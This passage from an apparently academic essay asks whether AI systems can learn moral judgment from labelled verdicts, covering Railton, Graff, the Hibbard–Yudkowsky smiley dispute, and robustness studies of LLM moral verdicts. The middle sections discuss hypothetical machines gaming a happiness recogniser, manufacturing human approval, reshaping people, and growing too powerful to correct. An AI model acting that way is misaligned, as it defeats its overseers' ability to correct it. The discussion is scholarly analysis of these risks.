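Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, gives a broader answer, in which the learner isn't limited to other people's verdicts. He argues that people learn morality with the same general abilities they use to learn about causes, places and other minds, and need no special moral faculty. In response to Chomsky's argument, he points out that infants learn much else without instruction. Before they could use an inborn grammar, they would have to pick out words from a stream of sound and work out what adults are trying to communicate, on evidence just as thin. If general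 learning can do that much, it may be able to do the rest. Railton grants that every learner starts with some unlearned dispositions, but he disagrees with the nativists about how specific these are.

Railton's most suggestive evidence comes from rats. A rat that explores a maze builds a map of it in its brain, and when the rat rests, the map becomes active again. Some of this activity traces shortcuts the rat has never taken. The rat has learned the maze's layout as well as which turns led to food, so it can prepare for a route it has never been rewarded for taking. Railton thinks people build comparable models of the social world, partly by simulating what others feel. With such a model, someone who had never heard anything about crabs could watch one struggle in the pot and begin to wonder whether boiling it is wrong.

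People do learn from examples, but those examples include more than labels. A child who pulls a cat's tail hears "no", but she also hears the cat, sees her mother's face, gets scratched and is asked how she would like it. A classifier gets the sentence "pulling a cat's tail" and the label "wrong". Pretraining makes up some of the difference, as Delphi's score with fewer than 2,000 labels suggested. But the comparison with children supports a narrower conclusion than defenders usually draw from it, which is that labels can be enough for a learner that already has a good model of what actions do to people. Children's success doesn't show whether pretraining on text supplies such a model.

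People sometimes learn from little more than labels, and the results are not encouraging. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2021) describes moral learning as practice in sorting. A child learns that hitting is wrong and that kicking is wrong, then groups both under "causing harm". The child ends up with something that looks like a moral code but is a large collection of sorted cases with no underlying rules. This is close to Dancy's view and to how a classifier learns.

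Taboos are an exception, because people consistently call them wrong without discussing them. McHugh and colleagues use this to explain moral dumbfounding, in which people condemn an act, such as consensual incest that harms nobody, and can't say why. The verdict stays put after the usual reason for it has gone, much as a classifier's might if it had learned the label and missed the point. (Some of these people may have good reasons that they can't put into words, so dumbfounding isn't always a mistake.)

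### Moral sensitivity and the gluten-free loaf

Graff (2024), a philosopher at Utrecht University, uses McDowell's ideas to argue against artificial moral judges. He asks whether a machine could reliably do the right thing across the full range of situations people face, even if it is not a moral agent in any deeper sense. It would need what he calls moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter and how. He thinks no set of rules can capture this skill, largely because human relationships are unique. What I owe an old friend, for example, depends on a shared history that no general description can fully capture.

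Graff grants that neural networks avoid the problem with rules, since they extract features from raw input themselves. His objection to them comes from Wittgenstein and starts from the sceptics' point that many rules fit the same examples. People who learn from the same few examples still mostly apply them to new cases in the same way, because they share a "form of life", a common biology and upbringing that lead them to find the same things alike, funny or outrageous. Networks don't share this form of life, and they sometimes generalise in ways that any person would find absurd. For example, changing a picture of a panda so slightly that a person would hardly notice can make an image classifier label it a gibbon.

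His main example is a care robot looking after a forgetful patient who must not eat gluten. From its training examples, the robot learns to step in whenever the patient tries to buy bread. Then gluten-free bread goes on sale. A human carer would see at once that there is no reason to interfere when the patient buys it, but the robot may have learned only to react to the shape of a loaf.

Graff gives two reasons to expect more training data to help less with moral judgment than it has with recognising images and producing language. First, a photograph contains everything an image classifier has to work with, whereas a moral situation includes tones of voice and years of memories that no training example can hold. Second, society keeps changing, and new technologies, such as recreational drones, create situations outside anything in the data. He accepts that a network might in principle judge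 as well as a good person, or better, but objects that we could not know this in advance. When people go wrong, we can reason with them, ask them to imagine being in the other person's place, and tell from their response whether they have understood. With a network, he says, we can only retrain it and look at the statistics.

This last point is the easiest to answer. It applies to a classifier that returns only a number, but anyone can tell a chatbot that it has misjudged a case, ask it to consider the patient's side, and read its reasons for changing its verdict. Graff could respond that such reasons prove little, because a system trained on human writing will produce appropriate words whether or not they are related to its verdicts. He may be right, but researchers can test whether a system's stated reasons predict its verdicts on further cases, and the test doesn't require a shared form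 of life.

The statistics can also be much more informative than he allows. Contrast pairs would show what the robot had learned about bread, which average accuracy would not. Its developers could offer it an ordinary loaf and a gluten-free one, then a gluten-free loaf and a bowl of soup thickened with flour, and see whether its behaviour depends on the gluten or the shape. Similarly, an examiner who wants to know whether a trainee nurse has understood a diet asks about a food that was not in the lecture, and doesn't rely on the trainee's tone of voice.

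Such a test works only if somebody thinks of the right contrast. Developers who had never heard of gluten-free bread would not have included it, so Graff's point about a changing society still applies here. A robot that can read the packet and knows why the patient avoids bread has a fair chance of judging the new loaf correctly without any test, because the concern about gluten predates the loaf. If the case depended on a concern that nobody had thought of yet, the developers could not write the contrast pair, and the robot would find nothing about it on the packet.

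## Can past verdicts settle a case that raises a new moral consideration?

The best-known argument that past verdicts cannot settle such a case came out of a dispute between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which ran on and off from 2003 to 2012. Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed training machines to recognise happiness, including from smiling faces, and Yudkowsky thought this would end in disaster. The dispute concerned machines far more intelligent than people, but much of it was about what a learner can get out of labelled examples, which matters for any moral classifier.

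### A recogniser of happiness

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposes making such machines safe by giving them an emotion, love for all humans, instead of laws to obey. Hibbard argued that laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the finished recogniser into much more intelligent machines, which would learn to do whatever the recogniser classified as making people happy. The recogniser would have the same role as the classifier in Jiminy Cricket.

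Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people, so he warned against reducing its values to a single number. In 2003 Yudkowsky objected that vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces would also satisfy the recogniser. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would build a rich model of the world, in which happiness went with family life, freedom and friends. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never concluded that he should replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

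In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with molecule-sized smiley faces and asked whether a sufficiently powerful machine would fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard replied by email that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to run the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a real one.

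Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as a person would. A program can tell a photograph of a face from a picture of a smiley by comparing pixels, but whether both belong under "smile" depends on what the category is for. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. On this view, more intelligence does not help, because a network the size of a planet, trained on the same examples, could draw the same unwanted boundary. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody would correct the mistake in time, because a machine too weak to make molecular smileys would never encounter one during training and so would never be taught that it doesn't count as a smile.

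Hibbard replied that people broadly agree on how to classify things, so a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them will learn their consensus wherever one exists. By then he had also replaced the fixed recogniser with a machine that keeps learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward. This is sensible, but it needs people to pass new verdicts on new cases, which implies that the old verdicts may not be enough. Yudkowsky thought the machine would manufacture the agreement by mass-producing things that resembled programmers saying yes.

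Hibbard (2012) admitted a related mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. His machine would have an incentive to alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley argument and now called it moot.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, an essay of 2008, set out the general case. With some arithmetic filled in, it runs as follows.

1. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white. There are therefore 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits.
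2. A concept such as "smile" includes or excludes each possible image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.
3. Each labelled image rules out half of the concepts that were still possible. A million labels leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000).
4. Of the concepts that remain, exactly half include any given unlabelled image and half exclude it.
5. The labels alone therefore don't determine the verdict on a new image. The verdict also depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data.
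6. People draw the boundaries of concepts such as "good" according to what they care about, and an unusual case can involve something that made no difference to any earlier label.
7. Whatever made no difference to the labels left no trace in them, so no learner can recover it from them.

Suppose only three facts about an action can matter: whether the owner agreed, whether anyone got hurt and whether the agent lied. There are then eight kinds of action and 2^8 = 256 possible rules for sorting them into "wrong" and "not wrong". Labelling five of the eight kinds leaves 2^3 = 8 rules that fit the labels. For each of the other three kinds, four of these rules classify it as "wrong" and four as "not wrong".

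The essay mixes two arguments. Steps 1 to 5 make a counting argument that applies to every learner and every kind of case, including rewordings. If this argument showed that classifiers fail on new cases, it would also show that no network could recognise a cat in a new photograph. Yudkowsky concludes only that learning depends almost entirely on inductive bias, and that a machine's bias may not match what its makers intended.

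Steps 6 and 7 form what could be called the no-trace argument, which applies only to new considerations. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, whose family fought over her feeding tube. He argues that showing a machine pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach it whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was kept alive for years with a severely damaged brain, so nobody who labelled those pictures would have had to consider such a case.

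Two imaginary labellers, Anna and Ben, agree about which of the Greeks are alive and which are dead, but Anna thinks that removing Schiavo's feeding tube is murder and Ben thinks that it isn't. If each of them labels the Greek pictures, their labels will be identical, so the same training will produce the same classifier from both sets. Its verdict on Schiavo will contradict either Anna or Ben. A better learner would have the same problem, because nothing in the labels distinguishes Anna from Ben.

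The Schiavo case is a less clear example of a new consideration than it looks, because in ancient Greece breathing and the capacity for consciousness nearly always ended at about the same time. A labeller who cared only about consciousness would have given the same labels as one who cared only about breathing. The capacity for consciousness might therefore have shaped every label without anyone being able to tell, in which case the counting argument applies to Schiavo too. The man who reveals facts about his brother by posting his own DNA results is a clearer example, provided that no labelled case involved a secret that belonged to two people.

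### The tank story

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained a network on half of each set. It classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tested the network on its own photographs and found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed all the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

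This may never have happened. Yudkowsky writes that he had come across several versions of the story and never found an original source. But this kind of failure does happen, as the shortcuts in the ETHICS dataset showed. The story illustrates why a held-out test can miss it, since the test photographs had the same flaw as the training ones.

The story of the classifier that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks is a poor guide to new moral considerations. Tanks and weather both appeared in the photographs and always varied together. A few pictures of tanks in sunshine would have exposed the mistake, but developers can't write a pair of cases that differ only in a consideration nobody has thought of.

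### Does the count matter?

Defenders of learned moral evaluation can accept every number in the counting argument and still deny that it matters, because nearly all of those 2^(2^65,536) concepts are meaningless, with boundaries that no person or network would ever draw. On this view, the relevant question is how a real learner chooses among the few concepts it might adopt.

Learning theory partly supports both sides. *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks* (Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, 2018) applies the no-free-lunch theorem to learned morality. Roughly, if every possible rule is equally likely to be true, no learner does better on unseen cases than any other. A learner can do well only if the true rule belongs to a narrower set that suits the learner.

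How much the narrowing helps follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the true rule is one of *N* candidates and that the learner picks any candidate that fits all *m* labelled examples. A bad candidate, one that errs on more than a share *ε* of cases, fits *m* random examples with a probability of at most (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−*εm*). The probability that any bad candidate fits is then at most *N* × e^(−*εm*). To keep this below some small number *δ*, it is enough to have

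*m* ≥ (ln *N* − ln *δ*)/*ε*.

If *N* includes every concept for the images above, this formula requires more examples than there are images. If the candidates instead have 1,000 adjustable numbers, each with 256 possible settings, ln *N* is about 5,545, and 111,000 examples are enough to be 99% sure of an error below 5%. Shaw and colleagues mention the suggestion that neural networks work because they favour functions that tend to occur in nature, but call this restriction "far too vague" to guarantee anything about moral actions.

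However, a classifier can do well with far fewer examples than the formula requires for a guarantee. For Delphi's 11 billion weights, the same calculation gives more than a trillion examples, yet Delphi needed fewer than 2,000 to do well on its held-out test. The formula covers the worst case and ignores pretraining, so counting possible rules is a bad way to predict how well a classifier will do on cases like its training data. The formula also gives no guarantee for other kinds of cases, because it assumes that the examples and the new cases come from the same source.

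It is also hard to say in advance which bias would be right. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed preferring the simplest rule that fits the labels. Another doubted that anyone could tell whether "tank" is simpler than "cloudy". If anything, "cloudy" is simpler, since a program can estimate it from average brightness. Favoring simplicity would then have led to the wrong rule in the tank story.

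Experience since 2008 has mostly favoured the defenders. In the essay, Yudkowsky mocked the idea that a network trained on winning and losing chess games would produce winning moves. Networks trained on records of games now play respectable chess, and the strongest chess programs use networks to evaluate positions. He was evidently too pessimistic about the biases of neural networks. But chess never raises a new consideration, because every position combines the same pieces under the same rules. Training on ordinary games would give a network no basis for valuing a newly invented piece.

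A good bias doesn't remove the no-trace problem. It may lead the classifier to give Anna's verdict or Ben's, but the classifier will give the same verdict whichever of them supplied the labels.

### What pretraining adds

The pretraining data of modern classifiers includes court rulings, newspaper columns and medical ethics papers about the Schiavo case, so it contains the considerations that the Greek pictures lack. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave an early version of this reply in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that a machine exposed to a wide enough range of material would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, even though people can't define these concepts well. He thought that engineers could then find these models inside the machine and make them its goals.

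Yudkowsky responded with an analogy to poisons. Poisons can't be identified from the substances alone, because a substance is poisonous only through its effect on a complicated body. Similarly, he argued, what people value can only be understood in relation to the complicated workings of human morality. A machine that learns to predict people will learn what makes them say yes, including cocaine and arguments whose flaws they haven't noticed, because it can predict their answers without distinguishing what is right from what people call right.

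This warning is fair for networks that learn from approval alone, but text records more than approval. People write about regretting a drug habit, being taken in by a bad argument, and customs that everybody once wrongly accepted. A network that predicts such writing well has to represent the difference between approving of something and being right to approve of it, though it may not use that difference in its verdicts.

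Pretraining therefore answers much of the counting argument, since it biases the network towards categories that people actually use. It also weakens the no-trace argument. Suppose that Anna and Ben label a broad collection of cases instead of Greek pictures, and that Anna condemns abortion and assisted suicide while Ben accepts both. Neither set of labels mentions feeding tubes. But if the network was pretrained on what people with Anna's other opinions wrote about Schiavo, it can use her labels to connect her with those people and guess her verdict on removing a feeding tube.

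All of this depends on somebody having already written about the consideration. Researchers could test whether a network can derive a new one by pretraining it only on text from before the mechanical ventilator was invented, fine-tuning it on verdicts from the same period, and asking it about a patient whose heart beats but whose brain has died. A good answer would suggest that the network can derive the consideration from what it has learned about people and bodies. The same answer from a modern network would be much weaker evidence, because that network may be repeating what doctors and philosophers have worked out since then.

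### How much is really new?

Another reply is that new considerations like the one in Schiavo's case are rarer than they seem, and that most apparently new cases recombine old considerations. The Florida courts decided her case largely by asking what she would have wanted, and people have carried out the wishes of those who can no longer speak for as long as there have been wills. Even the question of when to stop treatment is ancient. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates approves of the god of medicine for not prolonging the lives of people whose bodies were diseased throughout. A machine trained on Greek writing rather than on pictures of Greeks would therefore have had some relevant examples to learn from.

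Guarini's networks and Delphi coped with many new combinations of familiar considerations, so the counting argument is weaker here than the huge numbers make it seem, at least for combinations less bizarre than genocide that creates jobs.

The reply to the no-trace argument narrows the problem but doesn't solve it. If 95% of apparently new cases are recombinations, a classifier may handle those well, but its verdicts on the other 5% will still be guesses, and those cases may include some of the most serious. Nobody knows the real proportion. It also depends on how finely one describes the considerations, since "respect for her wishes" covers the Schiavo case only if someone decides that a remark she made years earlier counts as a wish about this situation.

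### The smiley test

When asked whether filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, Yudkowsky's own example, would be a good way to make people happy, current language models answer that it would not. Some critics of his essay think this refutes its warning that training could not fully convey the boundaries of categories such as "good".

The answer does count against the more alarming reading of the counting argument. Many boundaries fit people's use of "smile" and "happy", and these models have evidently learned one that leaves the smileys out. But the example is a weak test of generalisation, because people have discussed it online for two decades and the models have probably read the discussion. An equally strange case that nobody has written about would be a better test. Answering one question correctly is also easier than withstanding an agent that searches for whatever gets the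 highest score, as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

The smiley does not affect the no-trace argument. It raises no new moral consideration, since people already knew that a picture of a face has no feelings.

### Understanding a value without caring about it

The writer Rob Bensinger defended Yudkowsky differently in the comments under the essay. He argued that a superintelligent machine would know what people value, or could easily find out, but that knowing it would not make the machine care. Engineers have to give a machine its goals early, while it is too limited to understand human values well. By the time it does understand them, it may be too powerful for anyone to change its goals. One commenter objected that this assumes a strange design, in which a machine works out what is right but has no instruction to act on it.

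Bensinger may well be right that understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but this doesn't support the claim that machines can't learn moral categories from examples. He grants that they can learn them, and sees the danger in whether they will act on what they understand. The 2008 essay gave a different diagnosis, that the real problem was "one of communication". The timing has also turned out differently so far, because developers now pretrain a network first and shape its conduct afterwards, when it already understands much of what people value.

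### An argument from the halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that machines which infer their moral principles from data face another kind of limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will stop or run for ever. Passamonti applies this result to a drone on its way to bomb an airfield when civilians gather around the target. The drone has to reconsider the strike against its earlier commitments to destroy military targets, limit harm to bystanders and obey international law. No "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee in advance that the drone will reach a decision in every such case, and if it never finishes computing, it will bomb the airfield by default. Passamonti concludes that the drone can't be a moral agent, since a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances.

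The argument has little force against moral classifiers. Turing's theorem rules out a single method for telling whether any given program will stop, but it is often easy to prove that a particular program does. A trained classifier always stops because it carries out a fixed sequence of calculations on a description of limited length and returns a number. A language model that reasons at length before answering could in principle go on forever, but its developers can cap the length. The drone's designers could also make it abort if it has not decided within two seconds.

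Passamonti accepts that some of the drone's decisions are computable, and claims only that nobody can be certain beforehand which decisions it will reach. He says a human operator, by contrast, would always decide, but people sometimes freeze in emergencies. A machine that always answers may still answer wrongly, and the halting problem has no bearing on whether its answers are right.

### When people's own categories come apart

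The dispute so far rests on the assumption that Anna and Ben each have a verdict on the new case that a classifier can match or miss. Hibbard promised agreement with people only where they agree with one another. In the 2018 essay *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason to expect people to disagree in extreme cases.

Alexander starts from the fact that the person who ranks highest in one quality usually doesn't rank highest in a closely related one. People with a strong grip tend to have strong arms, but the person with the world's strongest grip probably doesn't have the strongest arms. He thinks the same is true of moral ideas. In ordinary life, making people happy, giving them what they want and helping them live a recognisably human life mostly coincide, so nobody has to decide which of these "good" refers to. Alexander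 compares these ideas to railway lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stops and then end in different cities.

| Action | Judged by pleasure | Judged by wishes granted | Judged by how humans normally live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing a child's toothache | good | good | good |
| Giving someone a drug for permanent bliss against her will | good | bad | bad |
| Helping a man to spend his life counting blades of grass, which he longs to do but finds miserable | bad | good | bad |
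| Forcing a contented hermit to marry | bad | bad | good |

Three people, each using one of these standards, could label thousands of cases like the toothache without disagreeing. The counting argument therefore applies to people as well as to networks. Each of us learned to use "good" from ordinary cases, and those cases fit several rules that give different verdicts on unusual ones. A person may also have no settled rule, and find on hearing about the bliss drug that part of her approves and part of her is horrified.

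If a case has no settled verdict, past labels cannot contain one, however cleverly a network generalises. This strengthens the sceptics' conclusion, but a classifier can hardly be at fault for missing a verdict that doesn't exist yet, and a person who had studied the same labels would do no better. Yudkowsky himself wrote that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would need full-fledged moral arguments to settle them. Such arguments can change what the participants think. Anna and Ben might start out undecided about the bliss drug, talk it over for a week and both come to reject it. A label collected then would record a verdict that neither of them could have given when the classifier was trained.

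## Do verdicts follow the moral content of an action or its wording?

People have a settled verdict on most actions, though not on the bliss drug. For these actions, researchers can edit the description to check whether a model's verdict depends on what someone did or on the wording. The verdict should change if the edit changes something that matters morally, and stay the same if it changes only the words.

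| What the edit changes | Before | After | Verdict should |
|---|---|---|---|
| a morally relevant detail | cutting off a village elder's beard to shame him | cutting off a village elder's beard to shave him | change |
| only the wording | "Am I the asshole for saying a spouse's love is conditional?" | "Am I at fault for saying a spouse's love is conditional?" | stay the same |

The beard example is a contrast pair whose halves differ by one letter, and the question about spouses is a rewording. A test that used only one of these kinds of edit would be easy to pass. A classifier that calls every action wrong passes a test of rewordings because its verdict never changes. Given contrast pairs with one wrong action and one innocent one, it judges half of the descriptions correctly but never both in a pair. A classifier that reacted to every word might do well on contrast pairs and badly on rewordings.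 Delphi's verdicts on ignoring a phone call were a small success in responding to relevant details, and pairs like these also make it harder for a model to succeed with a facsimile of moral judgement copied from similar text.

### The same quarrel told differently

The largest test of rewording comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which found that a model's wavering verdicts flip more easily than its firm ones. It used 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum that supplied the longer examples in ETHICS. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post, and four other models made 129,156 judgements of these versions. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

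Some alterations were trivial, such as adding a remark about the weather, changing a detail or removing a sentence. Others changed the point of view, either by retelling the post in the third person or by keeping the first person but removing the forum's jargon. The rest added a sentence meant to sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

| Model | Flips after a trivial edit (%) | After a change in point of view (%) | After a persuasive sentence (%) | Posts with any disagreement in three unaltered runs (%) |
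|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

The last column measures noise, meaning how often models change their verdict on identical text. The researchers conclude that trivial edits change verdicts little more often than noise does, which slightly understates the effect of the edits. Their noise figure counts a post if any of three runs disagreed, whereas a flip is counted only if one new verdict differs from the majority of those three. When the runs split two to one, only one of the three differs from the majority, so a comparable noise rate would probably be 3–5%, not 8.3%. Trivial edits therefore seem to change a few verdicts in a hundred that would otherwise have stayed the same.

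Changing the point of view has a much larger effect. Across all the alterations, 12.4% of verdicts flipped, and 58% of those flips changed whether the narrator was blamed. The rest did not, such as a change from "everyone is at fault" to "the narrator is at fault". A classifier that only decided whether to blame the narrator would therefore have changed its answer about 7% of the time. Verdicts that blamed everyone flipped 50.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person.

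In one post, a man described trying to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four found him at fault. The new sentence adds nothing about how he treated her, though a listener might reasonably like him less for saying it.

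How a researcher asks for the verdict matters about as much as how the narrator tells the story. On unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models had to give an explanation before the verdict. Moving the same instructions to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that answers to moral questions can depend on whether the options are called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Because *Fragility* fitted its evaluation prompts to the format of each story, some of the flips in its point-of-view results may come from the new prompt and not from the new narrator.

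### A bad smell before a moral choice

Another way to test whether verdicts are steady is to leave the description unchanged and put something irrelevant before it. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, took this idea from experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls seemed to make people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower seemed to make them less helpful.

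The researchers collected 30 short anecdotes and 30 pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant anecdote might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out bereavements and other serious events because these could excuse someone from a duty. In one experiment, the prompt consisted of an anecdote, the word "Later," and a choice, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The models were GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

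On 680 dilemmas without a clear answer, an anecdote moved the probability of choosing a given option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On 687 clear cases, the unpleasant anecdotes lowered the probability of the right choice by up to 30 points, with the largest drop in Llama-3.2-3B. But no model did more than 9 points worse after an unpleasant anecdote than after a neutral one, so most of that drop did not come from unpleasantness. Even a neutral anecdote, such as an account of getting ready for work, must have lowered this model's probability of the right choice by about 20 points.

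The emotional tone mattered much more when the models judged other people. For 500 situations from Delphi's Norm Bank, unpleasant anecdotes raised the probability that Gemma-3-4B would answer "wrong" by an average of 48 percentage points compared with no anecdote, and by 53 compared with a neutral one. Such a shift would raise that probability for a harmless action from 0.2 to about 0.7, past most thresholds. On 250 Reddit dilemmas, the shifts reached 28 points, but their direction varied between models.

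Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering did not help much either. In one case it reasoned that an earlier experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the model was predicting what a person would probably do rather than judging what the person ought to do. That may explain some of the results on choices, since people in a bad mood do sometimes behave worse, but it doesn't easily explain why Gemma condemned strangers because of a smell.

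### Edits that should change the verdict

Besides being steady, a good classifier must change its verdict when the moral content of an action changes. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, made an early attempt to measure this with the short narratives in Moral Stories. Fitzgerald retrained a RoBERTa classifier that got 99.55% on the ordinary test, then edited 188 stories to reverse the correct label, often by changing only a few words. In one edited story, a girl gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones. The classifier's accuracy on the edited stories was 51.58%.

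The classifier did a little better than guessing, although this result looks like chance. Every edit reversed the correct label, and nearly all of the classifier's verdicts were correct before the edits. If it had repeated those verdicts, it would have scored close to zero, so it must have responded to about half of the edits. It responded to only 6 of the 23 edits that replaced an object, as with the cigarettes.

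Words that stated a verdict swayed the same classifier too easily. Its accuracy fell to 71.65% on 328 stories that Fitzgerald retold in loaded language, for example by saying Sam "behaves morally" when he shoots a man over a parking space. Yet it made no mistakes when the edits changed only names or genders. Fitzgerald alone chose the new labels, and some may be debatable, but a gap of nearly 50 points is large enough to allow for some wrong labels.

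In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had both people and models rate edited moral scenarios. They chose 30 scenarios from a set on which GPT-3.5's ratings had earlier correlated with people's at 0.95, then changed the wording of each as little as possible while changing its meaning as much as possible. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the edited scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Centaur, which is Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

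| Original and edited scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Shielding one's partner / one's money from falling debris | 3.12 / 0.00 | 4.00 / 3.85 |
| Leaving children in a car on a hot day for two hours / two seconds | −3.35 / −1.87 | −3.90 / −3.65 |
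| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

Across the 30 scenarios, the edits moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. The models' correlations with people were between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original scenarios, but between 0.46 and 0.64 on the edited ones. GPT-4o-mini was told that surprising words were not errors, so it should not have treated "shave" as a misprint.

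Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar text and not to similar meanings, but their results support a weaker claim. GPT-4o-mini raised its rating by more than two points when rats replaced cats, and Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more than half as much as people's did overall. Matching text alone would not produce these changes. People's ratings are also an imperfect standard here, since some of the edited scenarios are absurd, such as one in which a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People agreed less about the edited versions, with an average standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 1.6 for the originals, and an average rating near zero may partly reflect confusion.

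The worst failures probably all involve rare cases. People write a great deal about campaigns to free the wrongly convicted and almost nothing about campaigns to free the guilty, so a model can do well on nearly all such text without attending to the adverb. Delphi's answer about genocide and jobs went wrong in a similar way. These edits recombine familiar considerations, and they show that a model can fail on a recombination even when the wording is almost identical to that of a case it judges correctly.

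### What the "moral" parts of a model respond to

Experiments on verdicts examine only a model's outputs. Other researchers have looked inside models and reported components that seem to handle morality, usually because they respond differently to moral and neutral text. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, point out a flaw in that evidence. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, but it also invites an evaluation of some kind and contains the word "morally". A component that affects how the model completes the prompt might be responding to any of these.

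To test whether verdicts follow an action's moral content or its wording, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Another norm (prudence, manners, taste or evidence) | 107 | greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
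| Descriptive | 40 | the harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

The researchers showed each phrase to 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, ending the prompt with either "is morally" or just "is". They scored each model's prediction of the next word by adding the probabilities of favourable words ("right", "acceptable") and subtracting those of unfavourable ones.

In their main test, the researchers examine attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They record each head's output while the model reads about comforting the child. The model then reads about mocking the child, but with one head's output replaced by its recorded output. If this makes the score more favourable, that head was carrying some of the difference between comforting and mocking. The researchers repeat this for every head and divide each head's effect by the total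 for all heads to get its share of the total effect.

Dividing by the total effect matters because almost every head has a larger effect on moral prompts than on neutral ones. Suppose ten heads have a combined effect of 0.10 out of a total of 0.50 on a moral pair, and 0.06 out of 0.30 on a pair about manners. The raw effects make the ten heads look specific to morality, but their share of the total is 20% in both cases.

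An earlier search had picked out ten apparently moral heads in each model. On the new pairs, these heads contributed about as much to judging violations of other norms, such as snubbing a host, as to judging moral violations, such as mocking a child. Their share for moral pairs was on average 1.00 times their share for the other norms when the prompt contained "morally", and 0.90 times without it.

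Without the word "morally", the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten randomly chosen heads, so they were not just responding to that word either. They also mattered for sentences that the researchers had not written. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing the ten heads' contribution cut the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable actions by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for random heads.

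The heads may not even be specific to judging conduct. In a further set of pairs, something good or bad simply happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt didn't contain "morally", the heads' share for these pairs was the same as for norms. (Language models checked these extra pairs, so this result is a little less secure.)

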